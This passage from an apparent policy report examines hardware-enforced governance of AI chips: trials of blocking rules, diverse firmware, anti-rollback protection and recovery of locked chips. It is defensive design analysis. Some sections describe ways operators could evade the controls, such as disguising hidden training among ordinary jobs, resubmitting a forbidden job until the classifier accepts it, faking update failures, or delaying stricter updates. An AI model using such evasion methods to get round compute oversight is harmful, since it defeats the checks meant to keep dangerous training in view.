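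Suppose the chips evaluate 100,000 representative jobs and reviewers find none that the rule would have wrongly blocked. By the rule of three, the true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. On a fleet that runs five million jobs a day (an invented figure), that rate would mean up to 150 wrongful blocks a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the authority would need 15 million jobs with no wrongful would-be blocks. The whole fleet could run that many in three days in report-only mode.

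The reviewers are more likely to be the bottleneck. If the rule would have blocked 200 of the 100,000 jobs, and reviewers check a random 30 of those blocks and find them all correct, up to 17 of the 200 could still be wrong. At that rate, the same fleet would have up to 850 wrongful blocks a day.

Large jobs are also rare. If the sample contains only 20 large training runs and the rule would have wrongly blocked none of them, the true rate of wrongful blocks for those runs could still be about 14%. One wrongful halt on 10,000 chips could cost more than thousands of blocked small jobs, so the authority should report results separately by job size.

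A count of zero may also mean that the rule isn't working. In one of Kimpson's tests, the data used to set the alarm threshold included permitted work that was missing from the main reference recordings, which pushed the threshold too high. The monitor then raised no false alarms but missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles the permitted work, because a monitor can catch an obvious case and still miss subtler ones.

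### What the trial leaves untested

Report-only mode does not test the code that blocks a job. That code must close the interlock, notify the owner of the reason and leave the chip ready for other work. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 came from code that ran only when engineers switched off one type of rule, and a chip could have a similar fault in code that runs only after a block. Scheduling software may also resubmit a blocked job repeatedly, which would never happen in the trial. The authority would still need to block some jobs on a canary group before enforcing the rule everywhere.

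A report-only trial can cause an outage. Google's policy with blank fields would probably have crashed its quota checker even in report-only mode, if the same program had evaluated it. The guarantee processor should run the candidate rule separately, with limits on time and memory, and drop the rule if it fails.

Once a rule binds, some operators will split or disguise their jobs, so a classifier that did well on honest work may do worse. When Gargiulo and Kulp hid small training updates among ordinary use of a model, their hardened classifier caught 48–88% of cases, depending on the model. An extra test raised this to at least 98%. Operators who dislike the rule could also fill the trial with odd but permitted jobs to make the rule look unreliable.

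Website and domain owners use the reports to repair their systems, and honest chip operators would want to do the same. But Petrie and Aarne warn that an adversary could keep modifying a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it. Immediate verdicts in a trial would let the adversary do this without losing any work. The authority could delay the verdicts or release them only for declared jobs, but corrections would then be slower.

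Forbidden work also continues during the trial, and 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^26 cap in less than six days. An authority facing an urgent danger might therefore limit the trial to a few days, long enough to check millions of short jobs but hardly any complete training runs.

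## Experiments and incidents on software diversity

Some faults will get through any trial, and a single one can stop every chip that runs the same code. An authority could limit the damage by having each chipmaker write its own governance firmware. A bug in one maker's version would then leave the other makers' chips running, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Windows computers but not Macs or Linux machines.

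Software diversity helps only if the makers don't all introduce the same bug. Most of the evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to one specification. All the programs run on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 journal paper by Knight and Leveson, describes the best-known experiment. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to test radar echoes against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all used the same specification and programming language, and could not discuss the project with each other.

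Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate, pᵢ, and calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same case by chance. The probability that none fails is

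P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures in a million cases would be 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives this number as 127. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

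A shared education doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, since in a preliminary analysis every one of them appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the same mistakes as others. One mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Two of the resulting programs failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

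The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem, so Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that teams with no contact at all should be expected to fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both their programs fail on a random input is

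average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, but real problems nearly always have some parts that most people find difficult.

Even a small variance in how hard jobs are to judge can make two firmware versions fail together far more often than if their errors were independent. As an invented example, suppose 1% of the jobs on a governed fleet are unusual, and each version has a 10% chance of misjudging any unusual job but never misjudges an ordinary one. Each version is then wrong on one job in 1,000. If their errors were independent across all jobs, both would be wrong on one job in a million. Because both err only on the unusual jobs, they are both wrong on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of jobs, or one in 10,000.

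Teams might share fewer failures if they deliberately worked in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989) proved in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that two versions can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. For example, one guarantee processor could count a job's declared operations while another estimated them from the chip's power use. Small differences are unlikely to be enough, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

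### What voting still gains

Shared failures reduce the benefit of voting but do not remove it. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that in the student experiment, a single program failed on 0.0007 of cases on average, while a group of three with majority voting failed on 0.00004, or about 17 times less often. The 27 programs' failure counts imply that the group's rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently.

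These are averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs. They also found that multiple versions were more reliable on average in every controlled experiment they knew of.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the shared failures on careless development and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on its team, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. There too, voting reduced the average failure rate, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

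So the critics were probably wrong about independence, but there are better arguments for diversity. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are more reliable than one carefully made program and worth their cost in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. A mass lockout of AI chips would certainly be expensive. However, it is hard to know how much protection a particular pair of versions gives. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot confirm independence when failures are as rare as life-critical systems require.

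### Programs written by AI

AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents from five suppliers. The agents made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200-case entry test. Over the million test cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the specified smallest circle that encloses them, and this mistake appeared in all three languages.

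Majority voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The worst 5% of single programs failed at least 429 times, and the worst 5% of groups failed at least 419 times.

It also matters which AI model writes the code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs by 12 models, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026, on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 27% when one model had written all three. Changing the prompt made little difference. Rival chipmakers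 that used the same AI model to write their firmware might therefore get much less diversity than you would expect from separate companies.

### Ethereum's client programs

Ethereum, a network that keeps a shared record of transactions, is a large working example of software diversity. Computers called validators propose and vote on blocks of transactions. Several teams have written separate programs, or clients, to one specification, and each operator chooses which to run. A block becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of the stake (the money they have deposited) support it. A bug that takes more than a third of the stake offline stops blocks from becoming final, and a bug shared by more than two-thirds could make an invalid record final.

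On 4 December 2025, nearly all the Ethereum validators running a client called Prysm had trouble because Prysm used up its computing resources. It had received votes from computers that were out of sync with the network, and it repeatedly recalculated old states of the record to check them. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks and that voting participation fell to 75%. Prysm's share had been about 23% before the bug, according to TodayOnChain's *Ethereum sees 25% validation drop post-Fusaka as Prysm bug nears finality loss*. Blocks kept becoming final because the faulty share was below a third, as *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirms.

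Operators fixed most machines by changing one setting, and the network largely recovered in about four and a half hours. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month without receiving the votes that triggered the problem.

A similar fault did more damage in May 2023 because it affected two clients. Prysm, which had about a third of the network, and Teku both struggled to process old votes. Participation fell to 40% on 11 May and to 31% the next day. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes the first time and about an hour the second. A third client, Lighthouse, kept working because it discarded the troublesome votes, so its different design protected its users, and not just its separate code. Offchain Labs thinks discarding them was the better choice on the day, but would have made things worse if the network had really been split.

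Validators also need a second program to process transactions, and at one point 84% of them used the same one, Geth, according to a Coinbase Cloud post that Blockworks quotes. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* describes the effect of a shared error on an Ethereum network, apparently the Holesky test network in early 2025. Most validators voted for an invalid record because they could not detect an error in the transaction data they relied on. One transaction program kept producing valid blocks, but the network took about three weeks to recover.

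Operators choose their own client, so an outage can reduce diversity. After the December 2025 bug, Prysm's share fell to 18%, and Offchain Labs warned that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network. Buyers of AI chips could react to a firmware failure in the same way, by moving to whichever maker was already the largest.

Ethereum's thresholds would not apply to a governed fleet, because chips in separate data centres do not need each other's votes to work. If a bug stopped a quarter of the chips, the rest could keep running their own jobs. Moving the stopped jobs to another maker's chips would be harder, because the software often needs changes first.

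### Two or three processors in one chip

A single chip can also contain diverse processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs of states could each design and make a guarantee processor, and that every chip could contain one from each bloc. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They suggest it might be acceptable, for example, if this raised the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

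The proposal to require approval from both blocs' processors makes sense as a guard against hidden backdoors, because neither bloc could use its own processor to permit forbidden work. But a crash in either bloc's firmware would stop every chip in the fleet, so an accidental mass outage would be roughly twice as likely as with one processor.

The same is true of individual decisions. Suppose each processor independently decides wrongly with probability p = 0.001. Two processors then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 0.002. If chips lock when their two processors disagree, and a million chips each make one decision a day, about 2,000 will lock daily. With three processors and majority voting, a chip decides wrongly only if at least two processors are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.000003.

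The table compares this with the earlier example, in which all the errors fall on the same unusual 1% of jobs, and with a bug that every processor shares. Each processor has an error rate of 0.001 in all three cases.

| Cause of the errors | Two processors disagree and the chip locks | Two processors agree on a wrong decision | Two-of-three vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
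| The same 1% of jobs is hard for all | 0.0018 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| One bug shared by all | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Voting reduces wrong decisions by a factor of more than 300 when faults are independent, but by a factor of less than four when the same jobs are hard for every processor. It does not help against a shared bug.

Voting is also a poor fit for the design's political purpose, because any two of three blocs could outvote the third, and a bloc that distrusts both of the others would be unlikely to accept that. Aarne and Petrie think redundancy would work best with only two blocs.

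Two processors can disagree even when both work correctly. Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers, because rounding differences had made programs in an earlier experiment seem to fail. Two guarantee processors could disagree because they round differently on a job very close to a cap, or because one loaded a new ruleset a minute before the other. The specification would have to define the rounding and the exact moment a new rule takes effect.

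Whether a chip should lock when its two processors disagree depends on how much harm a stop would do. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Stopping a train this way is safe, but stopping an AI chip unnecessarily is the accident to be avoided. The chip could instead fall back to a baseline ruleset that both processors had already accepted.

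### Few chipmakers to choose from

If each maker wrote its own firmware, the largest maker's share of the fleet would determine the size of the worst likely outage. Petrie and Aarne describe the accelerator supply chain as highly concentrated, which leaves less room for diversity than Ethereum has.

In a hypothetical fleet, one maker supplies 80% of the chips and four others supply 5% each. Each maker has an independent 1% chance per year of releasing a fault that stops all its chips. The chance of losing at least 80% of the fleet in a year is 1%, the same as if every chip ran one firmware with that fault rate. The chance of some outage rises from 1% to almost 5%, because any of the five makers' programs can fail.

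The share of chips running each program matters more than who makes the chips, so the authority would gain much more by requiring the largest maker to run two separately written versions of its software, each on half of its chips. If those versions failed independently, the chance of losing 80% of the fleet would fall to about one in 10,000 a year.

### The case for one open design

A single design would be easier to examine thoroughly, because several designs would divide the same reviewers' time. Aarne and Petrie think commercial security designs often suffer because firms hurry to release new chips and buyers cannot judge how secure they are. They expect a slower, open process to produce better designs, particularly if experts from rival states demand a reason for every choice.

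More versions would also give an attacker more to choose from. If each of five versions had an independent 2% chance of containing an exploitable flaw (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%. A state that wanted to break the rules could then buy the chips with the weakest firmware. Honest firms might also be treated unequally if one maker's chips allowed a borderline job that another's blocked.

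Several versions together are not always more reliable than the best one alone. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the strongest pair of AI models reached a reliability of 0.97 with voting, while the better model in the pair reached 0.98 by itself.

If designers keep the rule interpreter separate from the small piece of code that checks signatures and loads repairs, a reasonable compromise would be for all makers to share that code but have separate teams write the interpreters. Reviewers could examine the shared code line by line, and a crash in one interpreter would stop only some of the chips.

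### When every version obeys a wrong rule

Diverse firmware gives no protection against a cap specified in the wrong unit, because every version that correctly follows the specification would enforce it. Separating the teams that write the versions could make such mistakes harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to expose errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software, and it remains unsettled which approach is better.

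An authority could instead apply diversity when drafting the rule. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project whose developers independently wrote two formal specifications and compared them before anyone wrote the programs. Similarly, two teams could each turn an agreed limit into a ruleset, and a computer could compare the results before anyone signed. If one team entered 10^8 operations and the other 10^26, the mistake would be obvious. The comparison would miss an error in the limit given to both teams, but it would cost far less than adding a second guarantee processor to every chip.

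## Anti-rollback protection and the need to undo a faulty update

When an update goes wrong, engineers usually restore the last working version. Cloudflare ended most of its November 2025 outage this way, by sending out an older file. Owners of governed chips cannot have the same freedom, because an older ruleset may allow work that the current one forbids, and its signatures remain valid. Designers therefore add anti-rollback protection, which makes a device reject anything older than a recorded minimum version. But if the newest version is faulty, this protection also prevents a return to the one that worked.

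### Version numbers, counters and fuses

Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes how phones do this. Each system image contains a number called a rollback index. The maker's signature covers the number, so nobody can change it without invalidating the signature. The phone stores a minimum of its own, in memory where it can detect tampering. If v is the number in the image and m is the stored minimum, the phone starts the image only if

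v ≥ m.

The device then raises m, the lowest number it accepts, to the image's number v if v is larger. A phone that has moved from 42 to 43 will reject any image numbered 42 from then on. An image can carry several of these numbers, one for each separately updated part.

The minimum version must be stored where the software it restricts can't change it. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, which covers startup code for small processors, warns that otherwise an attacker could take over the running software remotely and replace it with an older, validly signed version. The owner of a governed chip controls most of the software around it, so the minimum should be stored inside the guarantee processor.

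Some devices record the minimum allowed version in fuses. According to Android Authority, a technology news site, a phone moving to a new security version permanently changes a microscopic fuse in its processor with a burst of voltage. This is strong protection against a determined owner, but it also makes mistakes permanent. Fuses can also run out. A hypothetical chip with 64 fuses that blew one for each monthly update would use them up in five years and four months.

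*Design for Recovery*, a chapter on Google's engineering practice by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, describes fuse counters as a serious reliability risk for this reason. It suggests using the fuses only to protect a small startup program, which keeps the minimum software version allowed in everyday use in rewritable memory that no other software can access.

### Phones that could not go back

In August 2022, Google warned Pixel 6 owners that they could not return to Android 12 after installing Android 13 (Android Authority, 2022). HotHardware's *Android 13 Is A One Way Trip For Pixel 6 Owners* attributes the restriction to a flaw in Android 12's bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The phones blocked only the old bootloader, and the rest of Android 12 could still run on the new one, as XDA Developers' *How to downgrade to Android 12 from Android 13* explains.

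In January 2026, trying to install older software bricked some OnePlus phones. The company said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next regular update, according to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so OnePlus presumably meant to release older software with a higher security version number. A chip that checked this number before overwriting anything would reject the old software and keep running.

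In both cases the owners wanted to return to older software but did not have to. The protection blocked them as firmly as it would block an attacker. Neither case involved a whole fleet failing on new software with no way back.

### A separate number for security fixes

Joyner and colleagues reject both simple policies on older versions. A device that accepts any older version lets an attacker bring back known flaws, while one that accepts none can't be repaired until engineers build and release a new version.

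A list of forbidden versions could be a compromise if it is stored outside the releases, although the list keeps growing. If each release carries its own list, an attacker can go back one permitted version at a time, replacing each list with an older one, until the device is running a flawed version.

Joyner and colleagues' more compact method gives each release a security version as well as an ordinary version number. Engineers raise the security version only for a critical fix. They raise the minimum one release later, once the fix has proved stable:

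| Release | Security version | Minimum it sets | Where the device can return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 8, with a critical fix | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If release 8 turns out to be faulty, the device can go back to release 7 until it has installed release 9.

This works well for ordinary firmware bugs but less well for rules. Owners might want to undo a stricter limit, so the authority would have to treat almost every new restriction as a critical fix. For as long as it allowed time to find faults in release 8, owners could return to release 7 and its looser limit.

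The authority could at least choose when that period ends. Joyner and colleagues mention that a central system could send devices a command to raise the minimum version. The operating licence could do this on a governed chip, since Petrie and Aarne's licences already include a minimum version. The authority could keep the minimum in its licences at 7 until it trusted release 8.

### Two stored copies

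Many Android phones can store two copies of the system in separate areas called slots. Suppose version 7 is in slot A. The phone writes version 8 to slot B and restarts from there, but leaves the stored minimum version at 7. It raises the minimum to 8 only after marking slot B as successful. If version 8 does not start, the phone can return to slot A without a new signature or a connection. If it cannot start from either slot, it enters a repair mode.

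A governed chip with two slots could recover from a crash at startup within minutes, but recovery from other faults depends heavily on how the chip tests an update. If an update sets a cap in the wrong unit, the chip will start normally and would pass any test that did not include real jobs. Once the minimum permitted version has risen, the chip will reject the older version in slot A, so it has no fallback for faults that appear later.

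A longer trial would catch more faults, but it would also give the owner more time to use the old rules. In a four-day trial, 100,000 H100s at peak speed could do about 7 × 10^25 operations, or 70% of the 10^26 cap used in the earlier examples. The old rules might also remain usable after the trial ends. In one arrangement that the Android Open Source Project suggests, the minimum rises only at the first restart after the trial succeeds, and a chip in a long training run might not restart for weeks.

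An owner could also fake a failure, for example by cutting the power whenever version 8 started. The guarantee processor itself should therefore determine whether the trial succeeded, and should limit how long a chip can stay on version 7 after a failed trial.

### Reissuing the old version under a higher number

The authority can also relabel the content of version 7 as version 9 and sign it again. Every chip that can still install updates will accept it, because 9 is higher than 8. Google did this for the Pixel 6. Android Developers' *Developer Support images for Pixel* offers modified copies of Android 12 with the corrected bootloader and the higher anti-rollback number, so programmers can test their apps on the older system.

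In Uptane, a framework for updating the software in cars, a carmaker that gives all versions the same number can switch between them easily, but so can an attacker who takes over the server that chooses each car's updates. Uptane therefore recommends raising the number whenever cars must not return to an older version. Going back then takes more effort, because the carmaker must use keys that it keeps offline to give the old software a higher number.

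Releasing an exact copy of version 7 as version 9 could be dangerous. If version 8 fixed a security flaw, version 9 has to include the fix, as Google's modified images did. If version 8 removed a signer whose key had been stolen, an exact copy of version 7 would make that key valid again. Version 9 therefore needs version 7's rules, the current list of signers and its own tests.

The version numbering can also go wrong. The Update Framework, a specification for secure update systems, describes a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker raises a version number so high that the device wrongly treats every later update as a rollback. A typing error could have the same effect. If version 8 went out as version 80,000, the authority could continue from 80,001, provided the counter had room. But if the error took the counter to its maximum, no higher number would be left, and the chip would either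 reject every update or accept old and new versions alike, depending on how it compares numbers.

Joyner and colleagues' remedy for a counter that has reached its maximum is to use a new signing key and special code to reset the minimum, which they consider dangerous in itself. This would not work if the counter were stored in fuses. It would be easier to have the chip reject any update that raised the counter by more than, say, 100.

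### A faulty version 8

Suppose a million chips have moved from version 7 to version 8. The table shows how each remedy would deal with four different faults.

| Fault in version 8 | Minimum raised one release later | Two stored copies | Version 7 reissued as version 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes at startup | Version 7 is allowed, but other code must load it | Chip returns to version 7 by itself | Works only if the installer runs without version 8 |
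| Has a cap in the wrong unit | Owners can reload version 7 | No help unless the trial includes real jobs | Works once the signers approve it |
| Fails after 30 days | Works if version 9 has not yet raised the minimum | Probably too late | Works if the chip can still install updates |
| Cannot install updates | Version 7 is allowed, but other code must load it | Works if the trial tests installation | No help |

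With the last and worst fault, version 8 runs every job correctly but cannot install version 9. Because the jobs run correctly, the chip marks version 8 as successful and raises the minimum version, so it can no longer go back to version 7 either. The authority might not notice until it sent out the next update, and all million chips would lock when version 8 reached the end of its permitted lifetime.

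To prevent this, the chip could install a harmless signed test file before raising the minimum version. It should write the file to spare memory, because an ordinary update would overwrite slot A, which holds the only working fallback. Better still, designers could put the installer in the small startup program, where a fault in version 8 could not affect it. If the installer fails anyway, someone has to reach the chip through another channel.

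The remedies cover different faults, so a governed chip would probably need all of them, which would be hard to build. Joyner and colleagues call even their combination of forbidden lists, security versions and key changes a huge undertaking, and advise engineers to add them one at a time.

### Waiting for the signers

A phone maker can reissue old software as soon as its own staff agree. Under k-of-n approval, version 9 needs k signatures, so the kth-fastest signer determines how soon the repair can begin. Suppose five signers would take 2, 3, 6, 20 and 72 hours to review and sign it (invented figures). Version 9 is ready after 6 hours if any three signatures are enough, but after 72 hours if all five are required. With a million chips locked, the longer wait means 72 million lost chip-hours instead of 6 million.

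The authority could require fewer signatures to restore rules that every signer had already approved. The signers might object if the old rules were looser. Suppose version 8 lowered the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, and one bloc reports that version 8 crashes on some of its servers and asks to return to version 7. If that bloc also has a training run that the new cap would stop, its rivals will wonder whether the crashes are a pretext.

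The other signers could ask for the crash records and try to reproduce the fault on their own test chips. They would have less to argue about if the authority always sent new code and new limits as separate updates, each with its own version number. The authority could then withdraw the code that crashes and leave the lower cap in force, much as the Pixel 6 could run an old system on a new bootloader. If the cap itself is wrong, reverting it does loosen the rule, but every signer can easily check for a unit error.

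Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. Returning to an earlier ruleset would then never loosen a rule, so chips would need anti-rollback protection only to prevent a return to flawed code. But the first ruleset would have to be very strict, and the authority could not add a restriction when it learned of a new danger.

### Delaying a stricter update

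Preventing rollback also lets a state cheat in a way that Aarne and Petrie warn about, by postponing a stricter update until its rivals have installed it and cannot return to the old version. If the old version had 90 days left, 100,000 H100s at peak speed could do about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in that time, or nearly 16 times the 10^26 cap.

A careful operator also waits before installing any new software, since others will find the faults first. A rival could not easily tell the two motives apart, and a state might well have both.

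Each state could first install version 8 with the new limit switched off, and its chips would prove remotely which version they were running. Once enough chips in every state had proved that they were running version 8, the signers would issue an order switching the limit on everywhere. A state could still hide chips by claiming that it had lost them. Because the limit would take effect everywhere at once, the authority would need to try it on test chips first.

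Two-copy updating complicates this, because a chip that is still trying out the new version can return to version 7. If one state's trials ended on Monday and another's on Friday, the second could use the old rules for four more days. To prevent this, the order that switches on the limit could also end every trial.

### Reverts signed in advance

When the signers approve an update, they could also approve a second one that would restore the old rules if the first proved faulty. Along with version 8, for example, they would sign version 9, which contains the old rules with the current security fixes and list of signers. A chip would install version 9 only after receiving a release order from a smaller group, perhaps two of the five signers. This group could decide when to restore the old rules but could not write new ones. The next regular update would be version 10.

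Strict limits would make this harder to abuse. A chip might accept version 9 only once, within 30 days of version 8's release, and run it for only three days. In three days, 100,000 H100s at peak speed could do about 5 × 10^25 operations, so two signers who released version 9 without good reason would gain something, but much less than from a 90-day delay. The other signers would have those three days to approve a proper repair or extend the revert. If they did neither, the chips would lock again or fall back to a baseline ruleset. Fixing a fault that first appeared after day 30 would require the full number of signatures.

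This plan is hard to combine with Aarne and Petrie's idea of signing devices that refuse to approve two conflicting versions, because a revert signed in advance closely resembles such a conflict. The devices would need a narrow exception for a revert that the signers had published along with version 8, and an error in that exception could allow the secret approvals that the devices were built to stop.

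The authority should also test the revert in advance by moving some canary chips from version 7 to 8 and then to 9. Joyner and colleagues recommend using the ordinary release system for emergencies, with its speed limits raised, because engineers use that system all the time.

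## Recovering locked chips: service channels and override keys

A signed repair is useful only if something on the chip can receive it, check it and load it. If a bad update has broken the firmware that does this, recovery has to happen out of band, through a channel that does not depend on that firmware. Server makers already build such channels, because a data centre cannot send a technician every time a firmware update goes wrong.

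In its 2018 *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the US standards agency NIST advises makers to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect corruption and restore a good copy. The 2017 draft covers GPUs. It also treats policies, the data that determines how firmware responds, as critical data that needs protection and recovery.

A ruleset would presumably count as critical data. But recovery in these guidelines means returning a device to a state of integrity, and a correctly signed cap still has its integrity even if it uses the wrong unit, so a chip built to the guidelines would not detect anything to repair.

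### How a chip with broken firmware starts again

Recovery begins with a program that runs before the broken firmware does. This program is usually stored in read-only memory (ROM), which can't be changed after manufacture, so updates can neither break it nor fix its bugs. Chromium's *Firmware Boot and Recovery* says that recovery firmware must be correct when a device ships, because users would discover a fault only when they needed the firmware for a repair.

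The ROM program then needs a good copy of the firmware, which could be a protected spare on the chip. Microchip's *Factory Reset (Immutable Recovery Image)* describes a factory copy in memory that nobody can overwrite, which the chip either copies into its working memory or runs in place. This needs no network, but the spare is never updated, so on a governed chip it would soon fall below the minimum version and anti-rollback protection would reject it. If designers exempted the spare from that check, an owner could trigger a recovery to bring back old flaws. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021) rules this out by requiring that a recovery not leave a device less secure than an ordinary update could. It is a draft for the Open Compute Project (OCP), which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware.

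The firmware can also come from outside the chip. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine when its operating system is not running. If the BMC supplies current firmware, the ROM needs only a loader and a signature check. Andersen and Edery describe a hierarchy that sets which components may recover which others. Its root, typically the BMC, is the minimum that must still work for anyone to repair the rest remotely.

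OCP's recovery standard specifies the exchange between the BMC and the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow*, which documents an open-source implementation, gives the steps:

1. The chip sets a status code to show that it is in recovery mode and waiting for firmware.
2. The BMC reads the code, identifies the chip and checks which recovery functions it supports.
3. The BMC sends the firmware in small pieces, each with a checksum that exposes transmission errors.
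4. The BMC orders the chip to activate the firmware, and the chip verifies it cryptographically.
5. If the firmware passes, the chip runs it or asks for the next part. If not, the chip reports an error and the BMC abandons the attempt.

A chip that has hung may never set the code in step 1, so the standard has a command that forces a chip into recovery mode at its next reset (Sampath, 2024). *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* also proposes that a chip could start without any stored firmware and receive it from a management controller each time the server powers up. The first part of the firmware has to be small because it travels over a slow link, which takes about four seconds to carry 200 kilobytes. The rest follows over a faster link.

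This would suit governed chips well. A restart would remove a bad update, provided the controller had a good copy to send. The recovery path would also get regular use, so a fault in it would probably show up during routine operation. The drawback is that no chip could start without its controller, and each controller would serve several chips, so one failed controller would stop them all from starting.

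CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source security block for data-centre chips, including accelerators, that can start in this way. Version 2.0, from July 2025, added the subsystem that handles updates and recovery. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the specification (CHIPS Alliance (2025)). Caliptra's firmware needs the owner's signature as well as the maker's. On a governed chip, that would let an owner refuse a faulty update, but also refuse one that enforced an unwelcome rule.

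### What current accelerators support

*Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025) reports that GPUs already have out-of-band recovery for faults that prevent an ordinary update. Some devices use the Open Compute Project's standard, and others use similar custom protocols. Joseph proposes adding support for these protocols to OpenBMC, a widely used open-source program for baseboard management controllers. Until such support is common, an operator with chips from several makers may need several repair tools.

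NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains how administrators can update the firmware of a server built around B200 accelerators through its baseboard management controller (BMC). They can list many servers in one file to update them together. After the update, most components need only a reset command, but a few, including the security chips that check other firmware, need a complete power cut. For that, someone must unplug every power supply, unless the rack has a power unit that can cut the power remotely.

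AMD (2026) offers a firmware tool for its Instinct accelerators that runs from the server's operating system with full administrator rights. The tool is convenient for routine updates but does not work on a server that will not start.

The BMC can also fail. Lenovo's *BMC Recovery* describes a BMC that loads a recovery copy of its firmware when the main copy is corrupt or will not start. The settings include the address of a server that stores the recovery copy, and an administrator who enters it incorrectly might not find out until the BMC fails.

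Remote recovery also gives attackers something to attack. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* warns that a BMC's privileged connections to the hardware are targets. An attacker who controlled a BMC could not make a chip accept unsigned firmware, but might keep resetting the chip so that it did no work.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a modified BMC could serve as the guarantee processor, which would avoid redesigning the accelerator. But the BMC is also the main channel for repairing the chips, so a ruleset that crashed it would stop the chips and disable that channel at the same time. Separate processors should therefore handle enforcing the rules and repairing the chips.

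### From a remote reset to a new chip

| What has gone wrong | What restores the chip | Who must be there |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantee processor has hung, but its firmware is sound | A reset through the BMC | Nobody |
| The firmware is corrupt or crashes at startup | Signed firmware sent by the BMC | Nobody |
| The repair takes effect only after a full power cut | A remote power unit, or unplugging the server | Nobody, or a technician |
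| The BMC has failed as well | The BMC's own spare copy, or repair by hand | Nobody, or a technician |
| The recovery program starts only through pins on the chip | Signed firmware loaded on site | A technician |
| A tamper response has blown the chip's fuses | A new chip | A technician with a spare |

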